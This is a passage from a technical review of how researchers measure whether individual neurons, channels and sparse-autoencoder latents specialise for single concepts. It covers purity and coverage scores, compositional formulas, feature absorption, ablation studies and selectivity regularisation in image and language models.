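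Filus and Pokuciński trained 54 autoencoders on the three image models and compared the two scores latent by latent. The rank correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.93 and were usually highest for DINOv3, where the embeddings inflate the MonoSemanticity score least. In one DINOv3 autoencoder, a latent responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. Its MonoSemanticity score was about 0.3, but its Tversky score was 0.05, which seems to reflect the mixture better.

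But the Tversky score measures shared context, which can differ from a shared concept. Suppose each picture activates ten latents, and one latent fires on all dogs and nothing else. If two pictures show dogs in different places and share no other active latents, their similarity is 1/19, or about 0.05, the lowest possible value for two pictures that activate the same latent. A perfect dog latent could therefore score as badly as the mixed latent above. And a latent that mixed boats and seagulls might score well because both appear near water.

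The lowest possible value also depends on how many latents the autoencoder allows to be active per picture. It is 0.05 with ten and 0.008 with 64. Filus and Pokuciński found higher scores in one design when they allowed only ten active latents, and the higher minimum may account for part of the difference. Like the MonoSemanticity score, the Tversky score excludes every picture on which the latent is inactive, so misses don't affect it.

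### From units to layers

Researchers often summarise a layer or network with an average. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) averages class-conditional mean selectivity over the units in each layer, then over the layers, to give one number for the network. A layer of 64 units therefore affects the result as much as a layer of 512.

Averages also depend on how units that never respond are counted. In one of Leon's networks, which sorted inputs into two classes, 83% of the hidden neurons were dead and the average largest share was 0.096. With two classes, no active neuron can score below 0.5, so the dead neurons must have counted as 0. The active neurons alone averaged about 0.57. Filus and Pokuciński leave out latents with a score of 0, so their averages can't show how many latents failed.

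Another common summary is the share of units that score above a cut-off. It is easy to understand, but the choice of cut-off can change which of two layers looks more specialised, as in this invented example.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.55 for every unit | 0.95 for 20% of units, 0.10 for the rest |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Share of units above 0.5 | 100% | 20% |
| Share of units above 0.9 | 0% | 20% |

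Plotting every unit's score in order avoids this choice. When Pach and colleagues did so, about 90% of the latents in an autoencoder as wide as the original layer scored higher than the original units. Among wider autoencoders, scores were highest overall with four times as many latents as original units. With 64 times as many, scores were lower overall than in the narrowest autoencoder, although the best latent scored 1.00. The number of high-scoring latents still grew with width, but their share fell. The widest autoencoder might therefore suit someone looking for a few very specific latents, but it would not suit someone who wants a typical latent to be interpretable.

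A plot of this kind needs a chance baseline, especially if the layers differ in size or the studies use different lists of concepts. Researchers can get one by shuffling the labels and scoring every unit again. If 5% of units exceed 0.3 after shuffling and 12% exceed it with the real labels, chance can account for fewer than half of those 12%. For scores without labels, researchers can shuffle each unit's activations among the pictures instead. Shuffling shows only whether units respond to anything consistent. Researchers need to compare the units with those of an untrained network to find out whether training made them more specialised, and with random mixtures of units, as in Network Dissection's rotation test, to find out whether single units are special.

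## Whether the mismatch lies in the network or in the human concept

A unit can score badly against every concept on a list because it responds to nothing in particular, or because the list lacks the concept it responds to. For the six-picture unit, the missing concept was "pet". For most hidden units, nobody knows whether a concept is missing or which one it would be.

### Descriptions built from AND, OR and NOT

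One response is to build new descriptions from a dataset's existing labels. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did this by extending Network Dissection from single concepts to logical formulas. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network, using photographs with pixel labels for 1,105 concepts. They counted a channel as firing on the 0.5% of pixels where it was most active.

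There are far too many formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search. It scores every single concept by its IoU with the channel and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of these to every concept on the list with AND, OR or AND NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length. For one channel, the search went like this:

| Formula | IoU |
|---|---|
| blue | 0.006 |
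| river | 0.08 |
| water | 0.14 |
| water OR river | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

One channel seems to respond most strongly to water that isn't blue, which has no label of its own. Another channel's best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included volleyball courts, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields raised the IoU to 0.17.

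The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. The match was still poor. If purity and coverage were equal, each would be about 0.18, up from 0.11 with single concepts.

The method also makes some gain likely. A higher maximum length still allows the shorter formulas, so the best score can only stay the same or rise. A low IoU is also easy to raise, because joining a concept with OR increases the IoU whenever the ratio of new hits to new false alarms is higher than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.059, one hit for every 16 false alarms is enough. That is still about 12 times the rate for a concept unrelated to the channel, so the added concepts are not just noise, even though most of the pixels they add can be false alarms.

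Mu and Andreas then read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen channels. They judged that 40 (31%) joined at least some unrelated concepts, as in "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". The other 88 seemed to combine concepts in a meaningful way:

- 50 joined concepts with related names, such as "sink OR bathtub OR toilet".
- 28 joined concepts that look alike but have unrelated names.
- 10 narrowed a concept down, as with water that isn't blue.

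The 28 lookalikes are the most relevant here. One had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which Mu and Andreas interpret as a detector of vertical rails. The dataset has no label for vertical rails, so the channel is polysemantic if judged by label names alone, but it may be specialised for a concept the labels leave out. However, they made this interpretation after seeing the pictures, and the formula's IoU was only 0.12.

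### Weak and strong activations

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) applied the same kind of search to all of a channel's non-zero activations, not just the top 0.5%, in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They used a clustering algorithm to divide these activations into five ranges, then looked for the best three-concept formula for each range.

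In the lowest range, the best formula was usually a mix of colours or other very common labels, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas came up for many channels. In an untrained network, the search produced formulas like these for every range. La Rosa and colleagues therefore call ranges with such formulas unspecialised. The table gives their results for the scene network, with scores averaged over channels.

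| Activation range | Share of channels unspecialised | Purity | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 93% | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Second | 37% | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Fourth | 0% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Highest | 0% | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The lowest range scores best on all three measures, even though random activity produces the same formulas. These high scores are not evidence of specialisation, because common colours cover much of any photograph and none of the measures corrects for chance.

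Higher activation ranges tended to match narrower concepts. One channel responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another matched unrelated concepts in different ranges, including windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues judged by inspection that about 85% of channels were polysemantic over the full range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues used a stricter standard, under which a channel counted as monosemantic only if its formulas for all the ranges were related, and they caution that their judgements are subjective.

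Scores that use only the strongest activations, such as Zhou and colleagues' purity for the top 60 pictures, measure a unit where it is most likely to look like an object detector. A channel that matched windmills in its highest range and closets in a lower one could get a perfect score. Weaker activations also affect the network's predictions. La Rosa and colleagues found that removing the activations in any single range changed between 10% and 14% of them. Removing the top 0.5% changed 13%.

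Counting every activation above zero as firing has the opposite problem. If weak activations are unspecialised, they add false alarms that aren't evidence of a second concept. Some of the 124,802 pictures that activate AlexNet's Monarch unit at least slightly may be such false alarms. Reporting purity separately for several activation ranges would show whether a unit's false alarms come mainly from weak activations.

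### A latent for roughly "the letter near the start"

Formulas are still limited to the labels in the dataset. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* treats both labels and units as sets of inputs. The concept "starts with B" is the set of tokens that start with b, and a latent is the set of tokens that activate it. The researchers compared concept sets with latent sets for 36 ready-made sparse autoencoders, using 168,964 tokens from the vocabulary of Gemma-2-2B, the language model in which Chanin and colleagues studied first letters.

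To find a letter's closest counterpart, they took every latent that fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens and chose the one that fired on the fewest tokens overall. The tokens on which this latent fires form the letter's "node".

There were 936 combinations of letter and autoencoder. In only 5% of them did the node match the letter, meaning that at least 70% of its tokens started with that letter. In the most common case (55%), the node contained a median of 97% of the letter's tokens but was 2.7 times as large as the letter. For a letter with 1,000 tokens, such a latent would fire on 970 of them and on 2,700 tokens in total, so

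purity ≈ 970 / 2,700 ≈ 0.36

This figure is approximate because it combines typical values from many letters and autoencoders. It is about ten times the chance level of 3.6%, the share of tokens that start with a typical letter, but nearly two thirds of the firings are false alarms. The high coverage is less impressive because the researchers only considered latents that covered at least 70% of the tokens starting with the letter. Choosing the latent with the best F1 instead gave the same share of matches, 5%.

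False alarms were generally more frequent when the letter came second in the token. Each letter's node contained 25–90% of the tokens with that letter in second place but not first, compared with 3–27% of the tokens with it in neither place. The researchers conclude that the latent's concept is roughly "the letter near the start".

Even this description is inexact, because the node for b also contains "getBean" and "listBox", where the b comes fourth or fifth but begins a word. The researchers tried to predict which tokens belonged to a node using four simple descriptions, including "contains the letter", and a rule written by a language model. The typical F1 was only 0.55–0.65. The latent responds to a real regularity that the label "starts with B" doesn't capture, but nobody has found a label that fits the latent well.

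The mismatch may also come from the autoencoder. A linear probe recovered the first letter from the same layer with 96% accuracy, yet few latents match it. The match also depends on how many latents the autoencoder allows to be active. The table covers three TopK autoencoders with about 65,000 latents. For each letter, the researchers chose the latent whose encoder weights were closest to the letter's probe.

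| Active latents per token | Average purity | Average F1 | Letters for which the latent fires on at least half the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.3 |
| 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 8.9 |

These latents look like fairly pure but incomplete letter detectors at 40 active latents, but look heavily polysemantic at 640. The language model and the labels are the same in every row, so neither can explain the difference.

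### What this means for absorption

Absorption, in which a latent for something specific takes over some of the cases a more general latent would cover, can't explain the most common mismatch. Absorption lowers the general latent's coverage without changing its purity, but the latents with this mismatch have almost full coverage and a purity of about 0.36. Conversely, redefining the concept as "the letter near the start" explains the false alarms but not the misses, because every token that starts with s also has an s near the start.

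Absorption explains some misses, but the latents that absorb tokens often don't represent special cases of "starts with this letter". In one autoencoder, the best latent for s missed 682 of the test tokens that start with s. Other latents absorbed 486 of these, and one of them absorbed 306. That latent fired on 4,379 tokens, of which 56% started with s. The rest contained "st" elsewhere, as in "estanding" and "RestController". Its concept, "st" anywhere in the token, overlaps with "starts with s" but is not a special case of it.

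This was typical of absorbing latents. About half of the tokens that activated them did not start with the absorbed letter. Many of these latents responded to a word and its translations, such as "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor", only two of which start with L.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* also reports that none of the 7,067 absorbing latents fired mainly on tokens where the general latent also fired. This is weaker evidence, because absorption means the general latent stays inactive when the absorbing latent fires. A latent that fired only on "short" would give the same result, even though every "short" token starts with s.

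To prove that full absorption is always best, Chanin and colleagues assumed that the specific feature occurs only with the general one. If the absorbing latent also fires on tokens that don't start with S, it may wrongly add the "starts with S" direction to them. Absorption would then trade accuracy for sparsity, and the proof would no longer apply.

Low coverage alone does not establish absorption. Only 19% of the tokens that nodes missed met the test for it. Most of the missed tokens were non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-". The language model itself represents the first letter of these words weakly, so in these cases the mismatch lies in the network.

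### Do networks have concepts of their own?

Some researchers think that human labels make units look less specialised than they are. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes two versions of this argument. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that machines have concepts that people have no words for, and propose inventing words for them. Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, argued in 2026 that neurons that seem polysemantic often detect one coherent pattern. On this account, the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a shape that cats and cars share.

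If any set of inputs counts as a concept, then every unit is perfectly specialised for one. Even a unit with random weights is specialised for "inputs that fire this unit".

A long enough formula can also be almost uninformative. La Rosa and colleagues warn that lengthening a formula can raise its IoU artificially. The risk is clearest in the second network that Mu and Andreas studied, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another. They built formulas for its units from a set of more than 4,000 labels, mostly for whether a particular word appears in one of the sentences, and tested the formulas on 10,000 sentence pairs. The IoU scores were still rising when formulas had more than 30 concepts.

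With so many labels, nearly every sentence pair probably has its own combination of words. AND can single out one pair, and OR can join any number of them, so a long formula could match almost any unit, including one that fired at random, by effectively listing the inputs that made it fire.

Limiting description length rules this out. With 4,000 labels and three ways of joining them, each added concept takes about 14 bits to specify. Picking out one of 10,000 sentence pairs takes about 13 bits. A formula that needs at least one new concept for every pair is no shorter than a list of the pairs. But a formula that covers hundreds of pairs with a few concepts captures a real regularity.

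The other safeguard is to test the description on inputs that were not used to find it. The geometric study used both safeguards. A language model was given 30 tokens that fired a latent and 30 that didn't, and wrote a rule of at most 20 words. In a separate query, it sorted new tokens using only the rule. It found a rule for 79% of randomly chosen latents, but only 26% passed the test. To pass, the share of firing tokens accepted and the share of other tokens rejected had to average at least 75%.

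This result gives some support to both views. About 89% of the latents matched no letter, prefix or form (a leading space or capital letter), so a researcher with only those labels would have missed many latents that have a workable description. But most latents had no short description that worked on new tokens. Better descriptions may exist, especially since the study used single tokens, which can't show whether a latent responds to the topic of a text.

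New inputs also need to appear in realistic proportions. One rule for the b node had an F1 of 0.93 on a balanced sample but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. A balanced sample contains relatively few tokens from outside the node, so it misses many of a broad rule's false alarms.

A short description that works on new inputs can still describe a polysemantic unit. If a channel responds to both castles and bathrooms, "castle OR bathroom" will fit new photographs as well as old ones. To show that a unit responds to a single concept, researchers need to test it on kinds of input that the description doesn't cover. If the channel that responds to cradles, buses and fire escapes detects vertical rails, it should also fire on cages and banisters, but not on a bus photographed from an angle that hides the rails.

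In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) used a similar design for whole layers. They made 18 kinds of picture, each combining a layout, a shape and a type of outline. They then trained probes to recognise a property such as "horizontal" in some kinds and tested them on others. The probes also worked on those, which suggests that the networks represented the property in a similar way across kinds.

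A test like this could settle the question for a particular unit. If the rails channel fired on cages and banisters, the dataset's lack of a label for rails would be little reason to call the channel polysemantic. If it fired only on cradles, buses and fire escapes, either it would need a different description or it would mix several concepts.

A unit might represent a single concept that has no short description in English. Researchers could still test this by inventing a word for the concept and teaching it to people with examples of inputs that do and don't activate the unit. People would then try to pick out unfamiliar kinds of input that activate it. If they did no better with the real unit than with one whose activations had been shuffled among the inputs, the word would not be evidence of a concept.

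## Whether a specialised response means a specialised function

Suppose a unit fires on every dog and on nothing else, but all its outgoing weights are zero. Its purity and coverage are both 1, yet removing it wouldn't change the network's output, because no later unit receives its signal. Another unit might respond to dogs much less reliably and still matter far more to how the network recognises them. Purity and coverage describe when a unit fires, not how it affects the network's predictions. Testing Freiesleben's second condition, that removing a unit also removes the concept's role in those predictions, requires an experiment on the network, usually ablation, which means switching the unit off.

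### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether ablating selective units does more damage than ablating other units. Their three networks were a small one trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They fixed one unit's activation at zero for every picture, treating a whole channel as one unit, and recorded how much the network's error on test pictures rose. They compared this rise with the unit's class-conditional mean selectivity.

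In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective channels mattered no more than others. Results were similar when the researchers used mutual information instead of selectivity, so weaknesses in the selectivity score probably don't explain them.

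Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. The five that did best on new pictures withstood the removal of channels better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to this removal and made their channels less selective. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might harm a network. But they measured selectivity only for whole classes, so a channel that responded to wheels would have looked unselective if several classes had wheels.

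### Damage to particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then ablated single units and examined the damage class by class.

One channel in the scene-trained AlexNet responded to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Ablating a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, ablation lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points, although ablating a single channel never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

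Both sets of results can be true because overall accuracy is an average over classes. These two invented units show how the measures can rank units in opposite orders.

| | Worst loss for any class | Loss in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 costs one class 50 points and the other 364 nothing | 50 points | 0.14 points |
| Unit 2 costs every class 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

Zhou, Sun and colleagues found this pattern in real units. Removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, but it reduced accuracy more on the class most affected. Averaging across classes explains less of what Morcos and colleagues found in CIFAR-10, though. That dataset has only ten classes, so if removing a unit lowered accuracy on one class by 50 points, overall accuracy would fall by 5 points, which is hard to miss.

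The worst loss for any class is also partly due to luck, because the largest of 365 noisy numbers tends to be high. The researchers had 200 test pictures per scene class. If an ablation changed 5% of the network's answers, and each change was equally likely to help or hurt, the worst-hit class would still lose about 5 points. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain losses of 23 or 50 points. They also ablated random mixtures of units, which would be subject to the same luck, and the worst losses were smaller than for single units.

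This shows that units have specialised effects, but a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to what those effects are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that used a unit's selectivity for all 365 classes to predict which class ablating the unit would hurt most. On two networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for 38% of units, far better than picking a class at random. Martin also ablated units and found only a weak association between a unit's selectivity for a class and its importance to that class. Units were rarely most selective for the class to which they mattered most.

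Removing the bed channel hurt recognition of youth hostels more than bedrooms, perhaps because bedrooms have other features that help the network recognise them. This suggests that the effect of removing a unit on a class depends both on how strongly the unit responds to that class and on what the rest of the network can still detect.

### Redundancy and compensation

Suppose two units fire on every dog, and the network answers "dog" if either of them fires. Removing either one has no effect, but removing both leaves the network unable to recognise dogs. Ablating units one at a time would therefore make both seem unimportant. This is a serious problem for any test of the redundant grandmother cells that Bowers and colleagues describe.

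Compensation can hide a unit's importance even without duplicates. Suppose a dog unit has a negative connection to a fur unit in the next layer, which keeps the fur unit inactive when there is a dog. If a researcher removes the dog unit, the fur unit becomes active and may provide enough evidence for the network to answer "dog" anyway, even though it didn't contribute to that answer before the ablation.

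Removing units in groups can reveal redundancy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues chose a class, removed the channel whose loss most reduced accuracy on that class, then the channel whose loss reduced it most further, and so on. Removing five channels lowered accuracy by about 28 percentage points for the average class, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random channels made a negligible difference. Average accuracy started at 50.6%, so ten of the layer's 256 channels accounted for about four fifths of it. This figure may be somewhat too high if the same images were used to choose the channels and to measure the drop in accuracy.

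*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* also reached different conclusions with the two methods. According to Leavitt and Morcos's summary in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), ablating single units confirmed that selectivity was a poor guide to importance, but ablating more and more units suggested that it was beneficial. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that several units can represent the same feature, and that a network could recover to within 4 percentage points of its original performance after losing about 80% of the filters in its most important layers. The remaining filters could therefore take over most of the work, though they may not have been doing it before the others were removed.

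Studies of language models have also given mixed results. Leavitt and Morcos cite one in which ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. In another, ablating a well-known "sentiment neuron", which tracked whether a review was positive, had no clear effect on performance.

Ablation can also make a unit look too important. It may fix the unit's activation at a value that is rare in that context, which may disrupt later layers. The choice of value also matters. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues, fixing channels at their average activation did significantly more damage than fixing them at zero.

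### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation tests a network that has already learned to use its units, so it can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by changing what the network was trained to do. They added a term to the usual training loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (mean selectivity)

The second part of the loss is class-conditional mean selectivity, averaged over units and then layers. Training minimises the loss, so a positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. The researchers excluded the output layer because the network can't name a class unless that layer's units are selective. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

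The table gives their results for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The third column converts each selectivity score into the strength of a unit's response to the class that activates it most, relative to its average response to the other classes.

| α | Mean selectivity | Response to favourite class, relative to others | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | – | about 25% |
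| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 2.1 times | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 1.6 times | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | 1.3 times | no significant difference from ordinary training |
| Below −3.5 | below 0.10 | below 1.2 times | increasingly worse |

Two networks trained on CIFAR-10 lost little accuracy when their units became less selective, though neither improved. ResNet20 remained as accurate when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and was only about 2% less accurate when it fell by a factor of 20. After the larger reduction, a typical unit responded only about 2% more strongly to its top class than to the others. A network similar to VGG-16 lost about 1% accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 10.

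Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the weakest setting. In ResNet20, the stronger settings left many units permanently inactive, but accuracy still collapsed when the researchers switched to an activation function that prevents this. Rewarding selectivity only in the last three layers of ResNet18 and ResNet20 also lowered accuracy, although these layers are closest to the output, which has to be selective.

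These results are strong evidence that an image classifier doesn't need units that prefer one class on average. They are weaker evidence that selective units are harmful, since only one of the three networks improved without them. We can learn little from them about units that are specialised for something other than a class. The selectivity score averages a channel's response over the whole picture, so a channel with a low score could still distinguish classes by where in the picture it responds.

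A network could also satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the most selective mixtures. Overall, these also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the network had not simply moved its selectivity into them. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective mixtures were about equally selective at every setting of the penalty. Specialised directions therefore remained near the output even when training discouraged specialised units, as the third view would predict.

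Selective units may also matter more during training than afterwards. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) concludes that class selectivity is important for learning in the first few passes through the training data. Whether a network benefits from selectivity also depends on the test. The same paper describes a follow-up in which Leavitt and Morcos found that raising selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors, while lowering it made them more robust to natural distortions.

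Ordinary training choices can also change how specialised a unit's effects are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used dropout in one layer, randomly switching off half its channels during training. Ablating a single channel in that layer afterwards did much less damage to the class it affected most than it did without dropout. Fewer channels passed Network Dissection's test for detectors, and the network was 2% less accurate. But ablations in the previous layer did more damage than without dropout, so some of the specialisation seems to have moved there.

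### Finding neurons by their effect

Researchers can look directly for the units that affect a task, rather than first finding a selective unit and then testing its function. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

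Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researchers scored every neuron by

attribution = (activation for the original prompt − activation for the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation would shift the model towards the original answer. The dog unit with no outgoing connections would score zero, because its gradient is zero. The score estimates the effect of replacing the neuron's activation with its value for the other prompt, without having to run the model again for every neuron.

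The researchers then took the highest-scoring neurons for each task and compared the sets by their intersection over union (IoU). The last column of the table shows the average overlap between two random sets of the same size.

| Neurons selected for each task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Ratio | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.025% |
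| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

Tasks in the same domain share more neurons at every cut-off, but how specialised the model looks depends heavily on the cut-off. Larger sets overlap more by chance, as Han and colleagues note, but this explains little of the drop in the ratio. Subtracting the chance level from the last row leaves overlaps of 11.5% and 7.6%, a ratio of 1.5. The neurons with the largest effects therefore serve a narrower range of tasks than those with smaller effects.

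Even among the top 0.05% of neurons, the sets from different domains overlap nearly 100 times as much as expected by chance, so some neurons contribute to very different tasks. These shared neurons may do something general, such as turning a conclusion into an answer.

Attribution is only an approximation, so the researchers also tested the neurons directly. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and replaced those neurons' activations with the values they would have had on the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. The drop was larger for same-domain tasks in all four domains, but the difference was not statistically significant for social reasoning.

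This is good evidence that sets of about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons in large language models are functionally specialised for broad domains. It doesn't show that any single neuron is specialised, or that any of them represents a concept as narrow as "dog".

### Domain neurons in mixture-of-experts models

Some language models divide the neurons in a layer into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. It would be natural to expect the experts in such a mixture-of-experts model to be its specialised units. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, instead looked for specialised neurons inside and across the experts of six models. Their texts came from five areas, including mathematics, medicine and code, and they scored each neuron by how much it added to its layer's output:

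importance = √(Σ (*p* × *a*)²) × ‖*w*‖

Here *a* is the neuron's activation for a token, *p* is the weight the router gives its expert, and ‖*w*‖ is the size of the neuron's outgoing weights. The sum runs over all tokens. It captures more than when a neuron fires, but it doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the answer, because later layers might not use what the neuron adds or might cancel it.

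The researchers selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58–74% of their top neurons, and samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

The same-domain figures from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues look much better than those from Han and colleagues, but the two studies made different comparisons. Han and colleagues found a within-domain IoU of 14.1% for the top 5% of neurons, which means that two sets share about a quarter of their members. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues compared two samples of the same kinds of text, which mainly tests whether the selection is repeatable. Han and colleagues compared different tasks within a domain, which is a harder test of whether the domain has neurons of its own.

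The format of a text also matters. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found an average overlap of only 35% between multiple-choice questions and free-form text from the same domain, against 61–67% within one format. Some of what looks like specialisation for mathematics or medicine may therefore be specialisation for a type of prompt. The same could be true of Han and colleagues' domains, since seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use the same template, although the researchers controlled for how similar the prompts were in meaning.

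In each domain, 13–23% of experts contained a disproportionate number of the neurons selected for that domain alone. Together, these experts contained 66–83% of such neurons, and the router tended to send them text from that domain. But they also contained neurons selected for other domains, so an expert is a poor unit for measuring specialisation, as a neuron can be when it responds to both cats and cars.

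The clearest sign that these neurons affect what a model can do comes from removing the others. The researchers removed half of the routed neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B and tested it on MBPP, a test of writing short Python programs. The model scored 4.0 when they kept the neurons that mattered most across eleven kinds of text, and 66.8 when they kept the same number but chose them using only the five kinds that involve generating text. The model's ability to write code clearly depended on which neurons remained, but removing half of them at once reveals little about any single neuron.

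### Causal purity and causal coverage

These studies ask two questions about a unit's effects that correspond to the two questions about its firing. The first is how much of the unit's effect falls on one concept, and the second is how much of the network's ability to process the concept depends on the unit. Let *E*(*u*, *c*) be the loss in accuracy on concept *c* when a researcher ablates unit *u*. Then

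causal purity = *E*(*u*, *c*) / (sum of *E*(*u*, *c*′) over every concept *c*′ on the list)

causal coverage = *E*(*u*, *c*) / (largest possible loss in accuracy on *c*)

If removing a unit lowers accuracy on "dog" by 20 points, on "wolf" by 5 points and on no other concept, the unit's causal purity for "dog" is 0.8. If accuracy on "dog" could fall by at most 80 points, the unit's causal coverage is 0.25. Some ablations improve accuracy on a few concepts. Researchers should report these gains separately, because subtracting them from the total loss could push causal purity above 1.

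For the bed channel, overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points over 365 classes, a net total of about 73 points. Youth hostels accounted for 23 of these, so the channel's causal purity is about 0.3 for that class, and it is about 0.2 for bedrooms. Both figures are approximate because the overall accuracies are rounded, but they are far above the 0.003 expected if the damage were spread evenly. A broader label covering every scene with a bed would give a higher value, so causal purity depends on the list of concepts, as ordinary purity does.

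The same measures work for sets of neurons. This table applies them to Han and colleagues' results for the top 0.1%, weighting the four domains equally. An unspecialised set would have a causal purity of 0.25.

| Domain | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains | Causal purity | Causal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.94 | 0.24 |
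| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points | 0.57 | 0.10 |

The language neurons affect almost nothing but language, yet replacing them removes only about a quarter of the model's accuracy on other language tasks. The physical and social neurons are much less specialised in their effects, even though replacing either set does about four times as much damage within its own domain as in other domains.

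The cut-off creates the same trade-off as the threshold for firing. The researchers repeated the experiment with different cut-offs in one model, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons replaced | Loss within the domain | Loss in other domains | Causal purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points | 0.81 |
| Top 0.1% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points | 0.75 |
| Top 1% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points | 0.61 |
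| Top 5% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points | 0.46 |

Causal coverage also depends on how researchers ablate the neurons. Replacing activations with values from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards a wrong answer, so the drop in performance reflects both how strongly the neurons can influence the answer and how much the model relies on them. In the same model, replacing the formal reasoning neurons' activations with these values lowered performance within the domain by 32.9 points, compared with 8.0 points when they were replaced with their averages and 6.2 when they were set to zero. A causal coverage figure therefore means little unless researchers state which method they used.

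Redundancy remains the hardest problem. Two dog units each have a causal coverage of 0 when removed alone if either is enough for the network to recognise dogs, and 1 if the network needs both. Researchers can deal with both cases by removing units in many random orders and averaging the extra damage caused by removing each one. The average is one half for each unit in both cases, so the two averages add up to the total damage from removing both units. The method takes a lot of compute because it needs many ablations per unit, and a network that has lost many of its units may no longer work in the way the researcher wanted to study.
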